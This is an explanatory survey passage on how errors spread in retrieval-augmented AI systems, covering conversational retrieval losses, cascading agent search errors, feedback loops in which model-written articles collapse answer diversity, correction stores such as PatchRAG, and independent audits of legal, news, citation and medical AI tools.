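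Better retrieval alone does not solve these problems. In a competition that used the benchmark, the system in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) came second of 38 teams in retrieval, but 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two rankings based on answers. Its developers mainly blame questions that could not be answered from the documents, which the system had no special way of handling.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) asked the same questions in one message and over several turns, to separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the questions. They used 750 questions that require several facts. A language model played the user and revealed one clue per turn, for example that a series "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten language models, using seven retrieval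 methods and also no retrieval.

The table shows the average F1 score with retrieval. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | One message | Several turns, searching with all user messages | Several turns, searching with the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 58.7 | 49.0 | 46.8 |
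| MuSiQue, two facts | 40.0 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| MuSiQue, three facts | 31.6 | 29.5 | 26.8 |
| MuSiQue, four facts | 20.0 | 17.6 | 16.5 |

On average, scores fell by 11.7 per cent when the retriever searched with all the user's messages and by 16.3 per cent when it searched with only the latest. Conversations with more facts were longer, but their scores did not always fall further. Without retrieval, scores fell by 17 per cent, which suggests that part of the loss comes from how language models handle conversations. Answers also became less consistent. When Handa and Azad ran each conversation five times, their measure of unreliability was 47 per cent higher than for single messages, although the best runs changed little.

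Handa and Azad identified two causes of the lower scores in conversation. Some retrievers did worse when the question was turned into a list of clues, even if all the clues were in one message. In other systems, the retriever found the evidence over several turns, but the model failed to combine it. Repeating the earlier clues nearly eliminated the loss for some retrievers. HippoRAG2 scored best on single messages and lost the most points in conversation, but it still had the highest average.

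The loss for real users is probably larger, because the score counts only the best answer in each conversation, and the conversation ends as soon as an answer is exactly right. A real user who receives three different answers can't tell which one to believe. The simulation also leaves out one way for errors to spread. The model received its own earlier answers, but the search query contained only the user's messages, so a wrong answer could not distort later searches as it did in the parental leave example.

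### Successive searches by an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent in October 2026 which university Peru's president attended. The first search returns the February article, so the agent records José María Balcázar as president and then searches for "José María Balcázar university". Even if the retriever finds an accurate biography and the agent reports it faithfully, the answer is about the wrong person.

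*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which the output of each stage becomes the context for the next. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agentic retrieval, adds that queries can drift away from what the user wanted as the agent rewrites them. If one agent plans and another searches, they may interpret the same subtask differently.

Agents still need to search in steps, because some queries depend on an earlier result. The prompt in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026), for example, tells the agent to find the linking name first and use it in the second search. Later searches can also correct earlier ones. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use the first results, or the model's uncertainty, to improve the next query. Some methods draft an answer and search with it, but the survey warns that this can put hallucinated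 terms into the query.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested how well several diagnostic methods trace a wrong answer back to the faulty search. They planted a known fault at a chosen step and let an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 continue from there. An error in the first search might not surface until after the third, and later searches could also repair it. They then applied the methods to the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

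On questions that required three searches, a method based on evidence coverage identified 91 per cent of the faults at the first step but none at the second or third. It scored well on first-step faults because it selected that step in 96 per cent of all failures. A language model used as a judge and a method that repairs individual steps located only 25 to 48 per cent of the faults at the later steps. In a larger test with corrupted content at the second step, they located 49 and 59 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that reads the log of a failed run may therefore repair the wrong search.

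Deep research agents, which search many times before writing a report, give an error more time to spread. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divides their runs into three equal stages. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first stage. This doesn't prove that the first stage is the most error-prone, because early errors have more later steps to affect and would lead to more errors even if every stage had the same number. The study also infers many of the links between errors from whether one false claim supports another, but both claims could have come independently from the same bad page.

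Errors do not always accumulate when several agents pass their findings along a chain. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports that later agents hallucinated less. This may be because they ran on stronger models. Combining sources was harder than summarising them one at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, summaries of all the documents from a search had a mistake rate of 62 per cent, while agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes.

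An agent can correct an early error only if it notices that later evidence contradicts that error. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists overlooking contradictions, relying on a single source and neglecting useful evidence among the typical errors of such agents.

### Answers that return as documents

Suppose an assistant tells an employee that the hotel limit is 250 pounds a night when it is 150, and she pastes the answer into the company wiki. The new page closely matches the question, so the retriever ranks it high when a colleague asks the same thing. He receives the same wrong answer, with the wiki page cited as its source. If he copies it into a travel guide, the corpus contains the error twice.

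The same loop can arise on the web when people publish articles written by language models. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated it with 1,019 questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For each question, the researchers collected pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

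In each round, the model answered the question ten times from its current references. It then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the content. The articles became references for the next round, in one of three designs. The percentages below combine the results Druck and Smith report for each model and question type.

| Design | What happens between rounds | Rounds (maximum) | Simulations | Collapsed at the start (%) | Collapsed at the end (%) |
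|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-authored articles replace every reference | 10 | 158 | 12.7 | 89.2 |
| Replace One | One self-authored article replaces one original reference | 20 | 368 | 7.1 | 87.2 |
| Search | One self-authored article joins a pool, from which the retriever selects ten chunks | 30 | 1,002 | 8.0 | 75.2 |
| All designs | | | 1,528 | 8.2 | 79.6 |

For comparisons, "collapsed" means all ten answers named exactly the same things. For advice, it means GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations collapsed. Gemini and Claude were tested only in Replace One, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. On the same 101 comparison questions, GPT-5.2 Chat, the version used in ChatGPT, collapsed on 88.1 per cent in both Replace All and Replace One and on 77.2 per cent in Search.

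The ten initial answers to a question about the best streamers on the video platform Twitch differed, and some streamers appeared in only two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had initially appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. Nine runs of the simulation ended with different sets of names, so the final list depended partly on chance. Across the comparison questions, even items named in every initial answer dropped out about 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

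A single article written by the model itself was sometimes enough to make its answers collapse much more often. In Replace One, where one such article replaced an original reference, the share of comparison questions on which GPT-5.2 Chat's answers had collapsed rose from 3.0 to 22.8 per cent. Replacing all the references at once raised it only to 28.7 per cent. For advice questions, one article raised the share from 21.1 to 50.9 per cent.

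As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any articles the model had written. The answers did not collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so asking the same question repeatedly did not cause the collapse. The control doesn't show whether articles written by a different model would have had the same effect.

### The test for self-preference

Druck and Smith measured how often GPT-5.2 Chat cited different types of reference on comparison questions after the first self-authored article had entered the prompt. The citation rate was 38.9 per cent for self-authored articles. AI authorship alone made little difference, since the rate was 9.4 per cent for original pages that a detection program classified as AI-generated and 7.4 per cent for those it classified as written by people.

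The self-authored articles might have been cited more often because they were better references. GPT-5.2 scored all references on eight qualities and rated these articles higher on most of them, particularly for answering the question directly. Among the 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2 per cent for the self-authored articles and 13.3 per cent for the originals. In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added an estimated 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

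This is good evidence that quality, as the model judges it, does not explain the whole difference, but weaker evidence that the model favours its own writing as such. Each self-authored article expands an answer that the model compiled from several original references, so it may support more of the next answer than any single original can. Druck and Smith also can't tell whether the preference comes from the articles' content, which matched the model's own conclusions, or their style. They suggest testing whether one model also cites another model's articles too often.

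### How far the simulation resembles the web

Druck and Smith added no new human writing during their simulations, whereas people continue to publish reviews, news and opinions on the web. A steady supply of independent articles might slow or prevent the collapse, but the simulations can't show how much would be needed. Replace All and Replace One also assume that the retriever finds the self-authored articles. The Search design drops this assumption, and three quarters of its simulations still collapsed. However, it adds an article on exactly the same question in every round, which is more concentrated than most web publishing.

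The researchers excluded factual questions because these have one correct answer, so identical responses are desirable. Collapse in this study means lost diversity, and the answers may still be true; ten identical lists of good restaurants can contain no errors. The loss affects reliability indirectly, because some operators ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. After a collapse, the answers would agree almost perfectly even if chance had decided which names remained.

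Druck and Smith both work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm. Some of the questions came from the firm's tool for tracking prompts, and marketers want to influence the answers to questions that compare products and brands. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, although Druck and Smith published their raw data so that others can check the results. They acknowledge that they have not proved collapse is already happening in commercial systems.

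The conditions for a chatbot to reuse its own answers may exist. A detection program classified as AI-generated 38.9 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent of those it cited in June. Nobody knows how many of these pages contained ChatGPT's own answers. Filtering out AI-generated text might help, but an article that a person wrote by hand from a chatbot's list of films would still pass the filter.

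### Stable accuracy with less evidence

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), an older simulation, measured accuracy on factual questions. It used 200 questions from each of four datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and started with a corpus written by people. Five language models first answered every question without retrieval, and the researchers added their answers to the corpus. The system then repeatedly retrieved documents, generated new answers and added those to the corpus, for ten iterations in all.

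At first, the added texts mostly helped the retriever. With BM25 on TriviaQA, the share of questions whose top five documents contained the correct answer rose from 62.5 to 82.0 per cent. Retrieval then got worse. Between the first and tenth iterations, this share fell by an average of 21.4 per cent on Natural Questions and 19.4 per cent on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The accuracy of the generated answers hardly changed.

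Retrieval could worsen without lowering answer accuracy because the correct documents were lost on questions that the models already got wrong. Early on, the top five results often included a correct document even when the model gave a false answer. As false answers accumulated in the corpus, they pushed the correct documents down the ranking. To take invented numbers, suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and retrieves a correct document for each of them. If it also retrieves one for 20 of the other 40 questions, retrieval succeeds on 80 per cent. If false answers later displace 16 of those 20 correct documents, retrieval success falls by one fifth, to 64 per cent, but answer accuracy is still 60 per cent.

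By the tenth iteration, the retrieved documents almost always contained the correct answer when the model was right and almost never did when it was wrong. After the first few iterations, very few answers switched between right and wrong. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would have seen nothing unusual, but a better generator could no longer have corrected the errors using the evidence that had dropped out of the search results. A reader who checked the sources of a false answer would probably have found several documents that agreed with it.

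Human writing made up less than 10 per cent of the top 50 results after ten iterations. Retrievers tended to rank the generated texts above human ones, but the number of generated texts also contributed. Five models each adding one text per question over ten iterations produce 50 texts, enough to fill the top 50. Chen and colleagues, like Druck and Smith, added no new human writing.

The two simulations' results seem to conflict because they measured different things. *Spiral of Silence* reports stable average accuracy on factual questions, which is possible even if each answer, right or wrong, becomes fixed. *RAG Collapse* measures how much answers to open questions vary, not whether they are true. *Spiral of Silence*, the older study, also found that the top five documents became more alike over time, so its results are compatible with a loss of diversity. Other differences between the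 studies may affect how fast diversity falls. The older study mixed texts from five models, whereas each model in *RAG Collapse* drew on its own articles, which it cited unusually often. The older study's models also date from 2023 or earlier.

### Whether corrections carry over

Users can interrupt these loops by pointing out an error, as long as the system then changes its answers. In the conversations tested by Rosenthal and colleagues, however, the models scored lower when the user questioned or disagreed with an answer than when the user asked a follow-up question.

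In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a system applies a correction to later questions. They measured the correction lag, the time until the system uses the correction, and then the system's accuracy on questions with the same meaning but different wording. An ordinary retriever barely carried corrections over to later questions, because the evidence attached to a correction may not resemble the next user's wording.

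Their method, PatchRAG, stores each correction as a question, a corrected answer and supporting evidence. It ranks the stored corrections by

score = λ · sim(new question, old question) + (1 − λ) · sim(new question, evidence)

where sim is again cosine similarity and λ is 0.5. If the new question has a similarity of 0.9 to the old question but only 0.4 to the evidence, the score is 0.65. The system puts the highest-ranked corrections into the prompt as examples, so a correction can take effect as soon as someone stores it.

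The next table compares PatchRAG with RAFT, which retrains the generator. Both use Llama 3 8B. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers, except for HotpotQA, where they are F1 scores.

| Method | Natural Questions, before and after corrections | TriviaQA, before and after | HotpotQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 36.4 → 41.9 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 44.6 → 49.4 |
| PatchRAG | 36.2 → 49.8 | 76.8 → 83.9 | 44.8 → 53.2 |

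Retraining also takes time, and when Bang and colleagues shortened it to reduce the lag, accuracy fell. PatchRAG avoided this trade-off, but half of its answers on Natural Questions still did not match the reference, even though the store contained an expert's answer to a reworded version of each test question. Some of the mismatched answers may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring requires an exact match. The method also depends on the embeddings. When they were replaced with BM25, which matches words, the average gain fell from 9.7 to 1.3 points because the reworded questions shared few words with the originals.

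Real users sometimes submit wrong corrections. With errors in a quarter of the stored answers, PatchRAG still scored 48.7 on Natural Questions. With errors in half of them, it scored 44.1, better than before any corrections, but its HotpotQA score fell to 42.6, slightly worse than before any corrections. Storing a right and a wrong correction for the same question had a similar effect. Letting anyone submit corrections also gives attackers an easy way to plant false documents. Bang and colleagues tested the system just before and just after one batch of corrections, and they leave open how it should resolve conflicts that build up over months of use.

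## Audits and reports from systems in use

Independent auditors try to find out how often a particular product is wrong by putting questions to it and grading its answers. Customers can't learn this from laboratory tests or simulations. An audit tests everything the vendor has assembled, including the corpus, retriever, prompts, model and filters, but auditors usually see only the question, the answer and the sources.

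Four audits cover law, news and medicine. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research tools whose vendors advertised them as grounded in real legal sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC rated AI assistants on news for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked AI search tools to identify news articles. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the program SourceCheckup to test whether cited pages support the answers to medical questions.

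| Audit | Date | Sample | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (Magesh and colleagues) | Tested March–May 2024 | 202 questions, three products | A false statement, or a citation that does not support the answer | 17–33%, depending on the product |
| Citations (CJR) | Tested February 2025 | 1,600 queries, eight tools | A wrong article, publisher or link | Over 60% |
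| Medicine (Wu and colleagues) | Published April 2025 | 800 questions, seven models | At least one statement that no cited page supports | Nearly half, for GPT-4o with web search |
| News (EBU) | Tested May–June 2025 | 2,709 responses, four assistants | A significant problem on at least one of five criteria | 45% |

The rates don't show which field is worst, because each audit counted something different. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A product can do well on one and badly on another. The rates also describe products from 2024 and 2025, which may perform differently today.

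### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The test used 202 questions, of which 80 were about general legal research, 70 about law that had changed or differed between courts, and 30 about simple facts. The other 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to make the tools look bad.

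The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer "hallucinated" if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and "incomplete" if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key statements. Another grader, using only the written rules, agreed with their grades on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (%, approximate) |
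|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. As with the conformal filters that returned many empty answers, the error rate can be low over all questions but high among the answers that people use.

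Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so a rate per claim might have shown a smaller gap between the two.

The questions were deliberately difficult, because lawyers need research tools most when the law is unclear or changing. Magesh and colleagues state that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate on lawyers' everyday questions, which only the vendors can see. The audit tested whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as some vendors implied, and showed that it had not. Hallucinations occurred on all types of question, including those from bar exams.

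### A real citation for a false statement

One answer from Lexis+ AI concerned drivers who can't produce identification. It described a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet as reasonable. It presented a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. Both cases are real, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*

A RAG pipeline could produce this error even if its retriever found the right case. The retriever looks for text that resembles the question, and *Lopez* fits well because a court that overturns a rule usually describes it first. If the prompt includes the chunk that describes the old rule but not the chunk that rejects it, the model treats the old rule as current law, summarises the chunk faithfully and cites *Lopez*. Alternatively, the prompt may have contained both chunks and the model may have misread them. Magesh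 and colleagues could see which documents the tool had retrieved, but not which passages the model had received, so they couldn't tell which of these happened.

Simple checks would not catch the error. The link opens a real case, and searching for later decisions that overturned *Lopez* would not help, since the problem is the case that *Lopez* itself overturned. A lawyer has to read *Lopez* to find out that it says the opposite. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI took an outdated standard for abortion law from a case that merely described it. That case was still valid, and LexisNexis's own citation checker marked it with a positive symbol.

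Automatic warnings can make an error harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Its AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from such a case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the answer first and then adds citations, leaving out flagged cases. If so, the reader gets no source to check for the statements most likely to be false.

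The researchers also estimated what contributed to each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 and 61 per cent respectively. One hallucination can have several causes, and the researchers inferred them from the lists of retrieved documents. These figures suggest where each vendor should look first, but they can't replace the vendor's own records of what each stage passed on.

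### What the legal vendors promised

Before the audit, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the Westlaw tool. Whether such claims are true depends on what counts as a hallucination. The answer about *Lopez* contains one if the term includes false statements and unsupported citations, but not if it means only cases that do not exist. A customer reading the advertisement could not have known which meaning the vendor intended.

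After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, which the audit does not cover. The company also said that it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it after they had published their first results, so they tested that tool in late May 2024, at least a month after the others.

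### News assistants

In the news audit, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants a shared set of 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated each response for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a point of view that is not in the source). The table shows the share of responses with significant problems.

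| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant sourcing problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

The overall failure rate was 45 per cent, or about 34 per cent without Gemini. A response could fail for giving no sources or too little context, so neither figure is the share of false answers. Journalists found significant problems with accuracy, including misquotations, in 20 per cent of responses.

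When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented satire from a Radio France programme as fact. It named the programme as its source, but the link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

The failure rate depended heavily on the question. Sourcing aside, 48 per cent of responses about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and subjects where facts and opinions are hard to separate. Different questions could have produced a much higher or lower average.

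The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't add such an instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. Their report does publish the questions and many of the answers, so readers can judge some of the ratings.

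The BBC had published a smaller audit in February 2025. By the BBC's own ratings, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in that audit to 37 per cent in the second. This suggests that the assistants improved, although the second audit used a new set of core questions. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the improvement did not come from declining more often.

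A Polish repeat of the study followed in January 2026, and Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports results similar to those from other countries. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the previous year's figure of 45 per cent.

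An assistant's sources can also change for reasons unrelated to its model. IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis by a British think tank, found that Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC for 52.5 per cent of news queries, while ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite it at all. The think tank attributes such differences partly to licensing deals and to publishers that block AI companies. A new contract or block could therefore quickly make an older audit out of date. The analysis did not test whether the answers were correct.

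### Finding the source of a quotation

The Tow Center's test was narrower. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. They graded an answer as partly incorrect if it identified the right article but gave the wrong link.

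Perplexity got 37 per cent of the queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free ones but also got more wrong, because they declined less often.

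Many of the links did not work. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 queries produced a citation that led to an error page. Links can fail even when the tool has identified the article correctly, so the reader may not be able to check the text. Other answers linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News. These may still let the reader check the text, but the original publisher gets neither the visit nor proper credit.

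Some publishers had blocked the crawlers that the tools use to collect web pages, so a tool might have had no legitimate access to the article. The researchers expected it to decline to answer in that case. Access did not ensure a correct answer. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner had a contract with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it.

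Fortune (2025) summarised the findings in March 2025 by saying that AI search engines are wrong over 60 per cent of the time "when citing news". The researchers gave the tools excerpts and asked where they came from, which people rarely do. They did not measure how often the tools answer ordinary questions falsely. They also ran each query only once, although the same tool can give different answers to the same prompt. An earlier Tow Center study, published in November 2024, found similar problems in ChatGPT alone.

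Of the companies involved, only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to requests for comment. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. Neither company addressed the specific findings.

### Medical answers and the pages they cite

SourceCheckup tests whether the pages cited in a medical answer contain what the answer claims. Its developers include the three researchers who wrote *ClashEval*. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail, as used in an earlier round of testing. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum. Five models answered them in January 2024 and listed their sources.

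The program then split each answer into statements, downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4 compare every statement with every page. A statement passed if at least one page supported it, even if the model had cited that page for a different sentence. Requiring the right page next to each statement would have produced more failures.

Because GPT-4 was both the grader and one of the models being tested, the researchers compared its judgements with those of three doctors. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view on 88 per cent of 284 pairs of statements and sources. The researchers also had the doctors check 100 pairs from Claude, in case GPT-4 favoured its own answers.

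About 30 per cent of the statements from GPT-4 with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only about 34 per cent of answers with three statements would be fully supported (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In fact, over half of all answers were fully supported, so unless most answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A user may therefore get several well-supported answers in a row and then one that is largely unsupported.

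The 2025 version of the audit tested seven models on 800 questions and found almost the same rates for GPT-4o with web search. The newer model apparently did no better on this measure, although the two rounds used different questions.

SourceCheckup measures something close to faithfulness, not correctness, and it doesn't test whether a source suits the patient. For example, a study of healthy adults might fully support a statement about a dose but still be a poor basis for treating a child.

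### How much retrieval contributes

Auditors of a finished product can't tell what retrieval contributed unless they also test the same model without retrieved documents, and vendors seldom offer that option.

The first round of SourceCheckup tested GPT-4 both with and without web search. The models without web access gave working addresses for only 40 to 70 per cent of their citations, while GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses. Retrieval thus largely solved the problem of nonexistent sources, but the pages cited still did not support many of the statements.

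Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three legal products. This is some evidence that the legal tools benefit from their databases, but the comparison is imperfect. The vendors published few technical details, though the Westlaw tool appeared to use GPT-4. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more often. Among questions that received an answer, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so part of the two products' advantage came from answering fewer questions.

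*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* reports a test in which GPT-4o answered 130 neurology questions four times each. Without documents, 60 per cent of its answers were correct and 12 per cent were wrong, with the rest inaccurate in some respect. With documents, 87 per cent were correct and 4 per cent were wrong. A Llama model with online search got 67 per cent right, but the test did not include the same model without search, so it is unclear how much the search helped.

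### Validation during operation

Developers can inspect their own systems, so they can explain failures that outside auditors can only count. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe three systems they built at Deakin University in Australia. Cognitive Reviewer helps doctoral students analyse research papers they upload. AI Tutor answers students' questions about a course and began as a pilot with 200 students in October 2023. The third was an experiment with 1,000 biomedical questions and had no regular users.

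In the first four failure points, the corpus lacks the answer, the retriever ranks it too low, it doesn't fit into the prompt, or the model fails to extract it. In the other three, the model has the information but gives an answer that is in the wrong format, has the wrong level of detail, or is incomplete.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that developers can validate a RAG system only while it is in operation. One reason is that few organisations have a set of questions and correct answers for their own documents. Another is that developers don't know in advance what users will ask. The developers of Cognitive Reviewer don't even know which documents it will search, because students upload them. A student may also type "Explain this concept further", which the system has to interpret from the conversation.

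The conclusion is too strong for a help desk with a fixed list of questions, or for a firm whose labelled questions represent future ones. It holds better when users bring their own documents or ask questions nobody anticipated. In those cases, tests before launch can find many faults, but the operator also has to sample real questions and grade the answers after launch.

The paper does not report how often each failure occurred, so it is little help in deciding which faults to expect most often. Its public release also leaves out the data from the two working systems, which was confidential. In the biomedical experiment, the automatic grader was harsher than the human reviewers, but the reviewers were not medical experts and may have missed errors that the grader caught. An operator who samples real questions therefore also needs graders who know the subject.
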